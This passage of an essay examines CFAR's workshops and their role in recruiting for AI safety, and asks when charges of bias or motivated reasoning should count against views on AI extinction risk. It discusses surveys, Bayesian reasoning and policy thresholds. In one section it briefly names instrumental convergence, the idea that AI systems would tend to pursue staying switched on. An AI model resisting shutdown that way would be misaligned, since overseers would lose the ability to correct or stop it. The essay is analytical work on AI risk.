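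A randomised trial would settle most of these doubts, and CFAR had run a small one in 2012. It admitted 15 applicants at random, with 17 others as controls. A year later, emotional stability and confidence in solving problems had visibly improved, but income, happiness and exercise had not. Keys warns that the trial had few participants and many outcomes, which makes false positives more likely. With groups this small, a difference has to be about 0.7 standard deviations to reach statistical significance, four times the rise in life satisfaction in the later study. The trial is therefore weak evidence on whether the workshops had benefits of a realistic size. CFAR did not randomise admissions for the 2015 study because it would have had to find people who wanted to come and then keep them away for a year.

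### The turn to AI safety

At first CFAR did not officially favour any cause. *Why CFAR?* (2013) described its long-term goal as creating people who would solve important problems, "whatever the important problems turn out to be". *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (3 December 2016) announced that CFAR would concentrate on the small groups of people working on existential risk, and on AI safety in particular. It argued that poor collective thinking was holding this work back more than a shortage of supporters. CFAR continued to run workshops for the public, partly because it needed the income.

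Salamon answered critics nine days later in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. She promised that CFAR would give students all the information they would want, even if it might lead them to conclusions the staff thought wrong. She also admitted that she had mishandled the question of CFAR's mission, especially with Julia Galef and Michael "Valentine" Smith, who had joined in 2012 to build an organisation that favoured no cause.

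One donor replied that they would probably stop giving. The donor argued that staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI would be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported this worry. AI risk also offers little feedback to expose such a mistake. Someone working on global warming can check the temperature, but nobody can easily check whether the risk from AI has fallen. A defender of the change answered that people can plan together more easily when they all know they share a goal. Both points could be right, since a group with one goal may coordinate well but be slow to notice its mistakes.

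### Counting impact

CFAR then measured its success by what alumni did for the world. For its *2017 Impact Report* (CFAR, 2017), it surveyed its 894 alumni, and its staff counted those who had an "increase in expected impact". A person qualified if the staff judged their new path to be high-impact and substantially better than their old one, and if CFAR had played a significant role in the change. The staff counted 159 people (18 per cent), including 15 who had worked at or with MIRI, 28 who were preparing for technical careers in AI safety and 32 who had mainly given money. About half of the alumni did not answer the survey, so the true number could be higher.

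This count can't show whether anyone's judgement improved. An alumna who thought hard about AI, decided the danger was exaggerated and went back to her old job would not have qualified. Dan, a CFAR staff member, later explained that the report left out personality and other standard psychological measures because they seemed less relevant to alumni's effect on the world. He also said no definitive measure of rationality exists.

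Involvement with the community was strongly associated with this kind of impact. Of those who qualified, 29 per cent had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7 per cent of the other respondents. Among people involved in effective altruism or the rationalist community before their first workshop, 32 per cent qualified, compared with 14 per cent of newcomers. CFAR pointed out that enthusiasm could explain both the involvement and the impact.

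Detailed profiles cover 22 of CFAR's most successful alumni, twelve of whom worked on AI safety. All twelve knew about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. The workshops may still have made some of them take AI risk more seriously or helped them turn an interest into a job.

### Better reasoning or better connections?

If the arguments about AI risk are sound, people who learn to reason well should find them more convincing. A good workshop would then lead people into AI safety even if nobody tried to recruit them. Some of the profiled alumni credited clearer thinking. They recalled considering unusual career options, or learning to think separately about how AI might develop, how people around them talked about it, and what they wanted from life. Keeping those questions separate could protect someone from social pressure. But CFAR had picked these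 alumni for their success, and they gave their accounts in interviews with CFAR.

Salamon's 2025 account gives more support to the recruitment explanation. She wrote that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from donors concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, for other AI safety work, or because they otherwise expected it to help with AI risk. She wrote that she was constantly frightened about AI and mostly valued participants by whether they might do good safety research, donate, or spread the community's culture. She and other leaders passed this narrow standard on to alumni. Her account is strong evidence about CFAR's incentives because it is unflattering to her, but it doesn't show how much those incentives affected any particular participant.

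Staff arranged small classes and work in pairs so that people would get to know each other, and many guests told Salamon that they had made their first new friends in a decade or more. Victoria Krakovna, who now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, had not thought much about AI safety when she attended a trial workshop in 2011. She moved to Boston that autumn, got to know rationalists she had met there, and took the danger from AI more seriously after conversations in that community. She later helped found the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk. Four of its five founders were CFAR alumni.

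Talking with friends can also be a way of reasoning, since a friend may pass on a good argument. But Krakovna's case doesn't show what she would have concluded if her new friends had found the arguments about AI weak.

Former staff disagree about how open the recruitment was. One series of workshops was meant to find researchers for MIRI, and someone who worked on it recalls that this was clear on the website. Staff had deep personal conversations with participants and then met to decide whom to rule out. This person found the combination uncomfortable but thought the staff treated people well.

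Duncan Sabien, who directed CFAR's curriculum for much of his time there and left in 2019, is far more critical. He wrote in 2025 that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first and had agendas they often left unstated. He would strongly discourage friends and relatives from attending, although he thought more than 95 per cent of participants had no such problem. He said he could not be more specific, which makes his charge hard to assess. Salamon rejected it, saying she had always felt a duty of care and had generally told participants about an aim such as recruiting when it affected how she dealt with them.

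She accepts a different criticism, that the workshops could damage how people think as members of a group. Tsvi, a former participant, thought CFAR was often very helpful but did not sufficiently treat newcomers as authors of the group's shared story. Someone who takes that story from others may adopt its conclusions about AI without checking them.

Salamon also knew of two people, among about 1,800 guests, who had full manic or psychotic episodes at or shortly after a workshop. Both had had milder episodes before, and one had taken cannabis. CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to come, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first.

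Another former participant's experience illustrates how motivation can grow without better judgement about AI. Ten years earlier, a workshop had finally got them to start studying how to make AI more capable. They now think the workshop's influence was harmful.

### An experiment that could tell

Researchers could separate the effect of the classes from the effect of the people attending by randomly assigning applicants to four kinds of retreat. Everyone would read the same arguments for and against worrying about AI. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

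| Retreat | If better reasoning changes priorities | If company changes priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning classes, among people worried about AI | More concern about AI | More concern about AI |
| Reasoning classes, among people devoted to other causes | More concern about AI | No increase |
| No classes, among people worried about AI | No increase | More concern about AI |
| No classes, among people devoted to other causes | No increase | No increase |

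Both could matter, in which case the first group's priorities would change most. The researchers would also need to test participants' reasoning before and after the class, because a class can change people's priorities without improving their judgement. If better reasoning caused the change, the people whose scores rose most should tend to change their priorities most.

Such an experiment would need many participants. Suppose that 10 per cent of people would normally make AI their top priority within a year, and that an effective retreat raises this to 20 per cent. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 200 people in each of four groups. The total of 800 is nearly as many as all the alumni CFAR had by mid-2017.

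An easier check would be to ask every participant about their priorities before and after the workshop, and count changes in both directions. If many people who arrived worried about AI had left less worried, the workshops would be harder to dismiss as recruitment. CFAR's impact report can't serve as this check because it counted only changes that the staff considered improvements.

On the existing evidence, recruitment and friendship explain the workshops' link with AI safety better than improved reasoning does. The successful alumni already knew about the risk, the staff were looking for such people, and CFAR never showed that its workshops reduced bias. The techniques may still have helped people act on what they already believed.

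### The return of the workshops

CFAR stopped running regular workshops in 2020. It held four in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, then a small experimental one in June 2025. According to its timeline, CFAR held its first main workshop since 2022 in November 2025. It planned another near Austin, Texas, for January 2026. In June, it announced in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* that a third would run from 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area.

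About two thirds of the material is old, including if-then plans and goal factoring. Salamon says that CFAR no longer aims to recruit people to AI safety, and that instructors should not present themselves as authorities guests should believe. All the instructors now work very part-time, which is meant to make it easier for them to admit that something isn't working, because they depend less on CFAR for income and a sense of purpose. Sabien doubts that the staff he distrusts have changed.

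The new approach gives donors who want more AI safety researchers less reason to fund CFAR. The November workshop lost about $28,400, and the appeal that followed fell short of its goal. CFAR's application on the funding site Manifund lists $150,000 in 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major supporter of work on existential risk, and $166,000 from a private donor.

If guests at the new workshops take up AI safety as often as earlier guests did, deliberate recruitment probably mattered less than Salamon's account suggests. But the comparison will be rough, because AI is now so prominent that many guests will already have a view about its dangers. With about 25 guests per workshop, collecting enough cases will also take years.

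## When does a charge of bias count against a view about AI risk?

Sceptics can point to CFAR's years of recruiting for AI safety and say that some people picked up their worry about AI from their friends. Worried people can explain everyone else's calm just as easily. Some of these explanations are charges of motivated reasoning, in which a person reasons towards the conclusion they would like to reach. Others are charges of a selection effect, in which the people or arguments we observe aren't typical. Such a charge can be true and still have no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

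### Why worried people might be wrong

Selection can mislead even if everyone reasons honestly. Suppose 1,000 people consider the arguments about AI. Nine hundred put the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent and 100 put it at 32 per cent, so the average is 5 per cent. If the 100 most worried people become AI safety researchers, a survey of those researchers will give an average of 32 per cent.

Arguments can go through a similar filter. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. In 10,000 tosses it will land tails about 100 times, so someone who reports only the tails can make the coin look biased towards tails without lying. Safety researchers look for ways AI could go wrong and publish the ones they find, but hardly anyone writes papers about ways AI would fail to cause a disaster.

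Money and status may then keep people in the field from changing their minds. A safety researcher who decided that the danger was small would undercut the case for her own job and might lose friends. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by a former researcher on bias in intelligence analysis who now works on AI safety, argues that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence and compounds over the stages of a complicated argument. For instance, raising the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises by about ten percentage points more than doubles his estimate.

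Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a similar criticism of the whole academic field of existential risk. The field has received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists, many of them very rich, and most of its researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Cremer and Kemp, its dominant approach combines strong longtermism with two other unusual views: that it is better for as many happy people as possible to exist, and that humans becoming something more than human would have great value. A future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years, but without major technological progress, could count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, though few people would call it one.

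Cremer and Kemp accept that a moral view can be unpopular and correct. Their criticism weakens estimates of existential risk more than estimates of extinction risk, because estimates of existential risk depend on what the estimator counts as a catastrophe, while people with very different values can agree on whether anyone is still alive.

### Why unworried people might be wrong

Companies that sell AI would lose money if customers and governments thought it might kill everyone, and their staff have salaries and shares to protect. Selection can bias a survey of AI developers too. In the invented example, the 900 people who put the risk at 2 per cent would be more willing than the other 100 to build advanced AI, so the survey could easily give an average of 2 per cent.

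People with no money at stake may find it hard to believe in an emergency when life around them is going on as usual. In the smoke experiment that Yudkowsky describes, 75 per cent of subjects who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did so when they sat with two people whom the researchers had told to ignore it. Experts can also dismiss a danger because it sounds absurd. When Leo Szilard suggested that a chain reaction could be used to make nuclear weapons, the physicist Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" and thought the possibility too remote to investigate.

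Extinction is also unpleasant to believe in. Psychologists have found that people tend to ask whether the evidence *allows* them to believe a welcome conclusion, but whether it *compels* them to believe an unwelcome one. Yudkowsky suspects that people search harder for reasons why humanity will survive than for reasons why it won't. Hope for a technology can have the same effect. Yudkowsky once expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology, and AI gave him no anxiety. After studying the problems in detail, he still expected the benefits but had come to think that the most powerful technologies carried the most difficult risks.

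### What the origin of a belief can show

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A child who thinks the Earth is round only because she saw it in a cartoon is still right.

But the origin of a belief does affect how much other people can learn from it. A clock that stopped at three o'clock is right twice a day, yet nobody can use it to tell the time, because it would show three o'clock whatever the time was. Similarly, a warning about AI is evidence of danger only if the person would have been less likely to give it had AI been safe. By Bayes' rule, a listener should multiply her odds that AI is dangerous by

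P(warning if AI is dangerous) / P(warning if AI is safe).

The table applies this to a listener who starts at 10 per cent, with invented figures for three people who warn her.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if AI is dangerous | Chance of warning if AI is safe | Ratio | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful expert | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| Someone who would warn her anyway | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
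| A developer who would lose money by warning her | 20% | 2% | 10 | 53% |

The second warning is worthless as evidence, so it leaves her at 10 per cent rather than closer to zero. Showing that worried people are biased therefore removes a reason to believe in the danger, but it isn't evidence of safety. The third warning is the most persuasive because the developer had a motive to keep quiet.

*Bias defended* (2024) argues that an unbiased person is generally in a stronger position than a biased one to keep her view when others reject it. But a biased person's view may still be knowledge. *In defense of bias* (2025) defends the possibility of such "biased knowing", and gives as an example our knowledge that sceptical hypotheses are false, such as the hypothesis that the whole world is an illusion.

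A charge of bias matters when deciding how far to take someone's word. A listener who can check an argument herself has much less need to know who made it, just as a valid proof is still valid if the mathematician who wrote it took a bribe. But most people can't check the arguments about AI very thoroughly, and even someone who can may have heard only the ones that a biased search turned up.

### The misuse of bias research

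Learning about biases can make a person worse at changing her mind. Yudkowsky describes experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which students read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disagreed with, and their views were further apart after they read a balanced set of arguments. Those who knew more about politics were more prone to these biases, because they had more knowledge to use against unwelcome arguments.

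People can also use knowledge of biases to attack their opponents. Someone who looks for bias only in her opponents will find it, since people are biased about most things. The bias blind spot makes it hard for her to notice that she hasn't looked at herself. Yudkowsky warned that any true but uncomfortable idea will seem to fit the pattern of some psychological error. He advised first showing that an opponent has the facts wrong, since the psychology hardly matters if the facts are right.

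Scott Alexander made a broader case against accusations of bias in Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019). He pointed out that almost anyone can be accused of bias in either direction. He himself might lean conservative because he is a well-off straight white man, or liberal because he is an atheist psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. People also mostly notice the biases that hurt their own side. In one study, supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians watched the same video, meant to be neutral, and each group thought it favoured the other. Someone who is told he may be biased often can't use the information, because his opinion still seems right when he examines it again.

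It isn't clear whether having a stake in a question should make someone more or less credible. Most people would trust a scientist over a tobacco executive about cigarettes. But if a medieval king and a Jew had debated whether to expel the Jews from England, it would have been perverse to discount the Jew's opinion because he had more to lose. Both considerations apply to AI developers, who know more about their systems than outsiders do and also have more to gain from them.

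Alexander largely agrees that courts, journals and governments have good reason to ask about conflicts of interest. He thinks it is fair to raise a bias if it is surprising news (for example, that a drug's manufacturer ran the study showing that the drug works), if someone has measured it, or if a less biased source is available. Many conflicts of interest meet at least one of these conditions.

In *Industry funding by itself is not a reason for rating down studies*, Agarwal and Guyatt (2024) acknowledge that industry-funded studies are more likely to be enthusiastic about the treatment. As their title indicates, they don't think industry funding alone is enough to mark a study down. That is sensible for a drug trial, because readers can examine its design and results. Someone's hunch about extinction can't be checked in this way, so the person's interests deserve more weight.

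### Why experts and audiences disagree

Three recent studies investigated why people disagree about AI risk. Each is relevant to whether bias is a plausible explanation, though none measured motives.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and asked how well they knew AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, like staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of that term. Experts who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the others.

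Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be so, but worry also leads people to read about AI safety, and people who join a community learn its vocabulary along with its opinions. People who can explain rising signs probably believe in astrology more than most people do, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. About 10 per cent of the people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded his work.

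Field also gave each expert one of four short readings, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the readings clearly changed the experts' views. If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, a good summary should have had some effect, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the conclusions and premises in what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers. The conclusions conflicted in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, and the researchers looked for the basic disagreements behind those conflicts. Forecasts made up 11 per cent of the premises but 26 per cent of the basic disagreements, and claims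 about cause and effect made up 29 per cent of the premises and 40 per cent of the disagreements. Values and present facts each made up a smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises.

One of the pairs was Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks it is impossible to guarantee control of a superintelligent AI. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

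This shows there are substantial arguments to weigh, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning on either side. A person who wants to believe that AI is safe will naturally choose an optimistic forecast, and the forecast will then appear in the analysis as his reason. Koçak and colleagues say that the reasoning people express may differ from the reasoning that led to their opinions. Podcast guests are also an unusual group, and their host chose them.

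The third study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, took place at a talk that Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Eighty-nine people answered the same survey before and after. Their mean estimate of the risk rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5 to 56.9, and 61 per cent of them gave the same answer twice. The median rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which overstates the change. The table shows how the change varied with how much people said they already knew.

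| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have changed their answers most because they had the most to learn, or because they had never heard the best replies to the arguments. The study can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of a confident speaker and a sympathetic audience, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to give higher answers. Soares was also reporting on the effect of his own talk. A comparison group that heard an equally good sceptic would help separate these effects. If newcomers in that group changed their answers just as much in the other direction, the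 study would mainly have shown that newcomers tend to agree with the speaker they heard most recently.

Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who didn't. This seems to conflict with Field's result, but the audience had chosen to attend an event for a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so unworried people may have stayed away, however much they knew.

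### A test in four steps

A charge of bias deserves weight to the extent that the person making it can show four things:

1. The effect is real, and not a laboratory result that failed to replicate.
2. It operates in the people accused, and not just in people generally.
3. Its direction is known, and so, at least roughly, is its size.
4. Someone has weighed the arguments separately, so that the bias explains only what they leave unexplained.

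The charge that safety researchers are worried because of the people around them does well on the first two steps. People on both sides of the eight-week debate about AI risk said that a change of mind among their peers would affect their own estimates, and Salamon's account of CFAR describes a community that sought out people who might work on AI safety. This bias would clearly raise estimates of the risk, though the size of the effect is uncertain. For comparison, AI researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of advanced AI still gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, while people at a meeting on existential risk gave 25 per cent for a similar outcome from any cause. Selection and friendship could explain much of that gap, but they can't easily explain the 5 per cent. Nor does the charge affect the strength of Carlsmith's six premises.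 It is therefore a good reason not to treat the average opinion at a safety conference as the verdict of experts, but it gives little reason to put the risk near zero.

The corresponding charge against AI companies is that their staff play down the danger because they profit from AI. The medical evidence shows that commercial interest can have this effect, but it is less clear whether it does so in AI. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 5), but the survey included so few people from industry that the difference could easily be due to chance. People in industry were also less inclined than academics to say that safety work wastes time. And in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global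 priority.

A financial motive is poor evidence against a view about AI risk if it can explain both reassurance and alarm. Companies could gain by playing down the risk of extinction, but some critics accuse them of talking it up to make their products look powerful, attract investment and draw attention away from present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the rise in investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about these risks, but readers can check the argument without trusting him.

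LeCun's case for optimism also has to be judged on whether progress will be gradual and failures recoverable. The charge of commercial interest is much stronger when a company says that its own model is safe and only the company has seen the evidence. In that case, the direction of the bias is obvious, and people can ask for tests by outsiders instead.

### Should governments ignore the probabilities?

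If motives, friendships and question wording can all shift an estimate of AI risk, governments might do better not to use one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that these estimates are speculation presented as measurement. Governments have to choose which dangers to take seriously, and they give little attention to some, such as an alien invasion. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from craters and orbits, but nobody has a comparable record or theory for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore keep forecasts of rare, unique or distant events out of policy unless the events involve purely physical systems.

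Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that such probabilities can be useful for policy. According to a summary of the piece, two of her reasons are that probabilities let people keep track of who forecasts AI progress well and that they complement other tools, such as planning for several scenarios. The first reason is sound for AI progress but not for extinction, since accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-range questions had almost no correlation with long-run estimates. A better defence is that officials who refuse to state a probability still have to decide, and their decision will imply that the risk is above or below some level. Stating a probability at least lets other people criticise it.

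Unreliability also undermines reassuring estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a tiny risk has really calculated it on the assumption that her argument contains no mistake. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the original estimate. Ord and colleagues used the safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. Arguments about AI are much less secure than those in physics, so anyone who puts the risk from AI at one in a billion needs to be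 extraordinarily sure of their reasoning.

This doesn't mean governments should act on every alarming suggestion. Yudkowsky feared that if mentioning an existential risk were enough to stop a project, scientists would never mention one again.

How precise an estimate has to be depends on the policy. A safety measure that removes 1 per cent of the risk that AI kills all eight billion people alive, and whose downsides are as bad as the loss of 1,000 lives, is worth having if the risk is above 1 in 80,000. Superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and AI specialists' 3 per cent are both far above that, so a government could adopt the measure without deciding between them, unless it believed a much lower figure, such as the college graduates' 1 in 30 million. A long pause in AI development might remove a tenth of the risk but delay new medicines, which would lead to 10 million deaths. That pause would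 be worth having only if the risk is above 1.25 per cent, which is true on the specialists' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.
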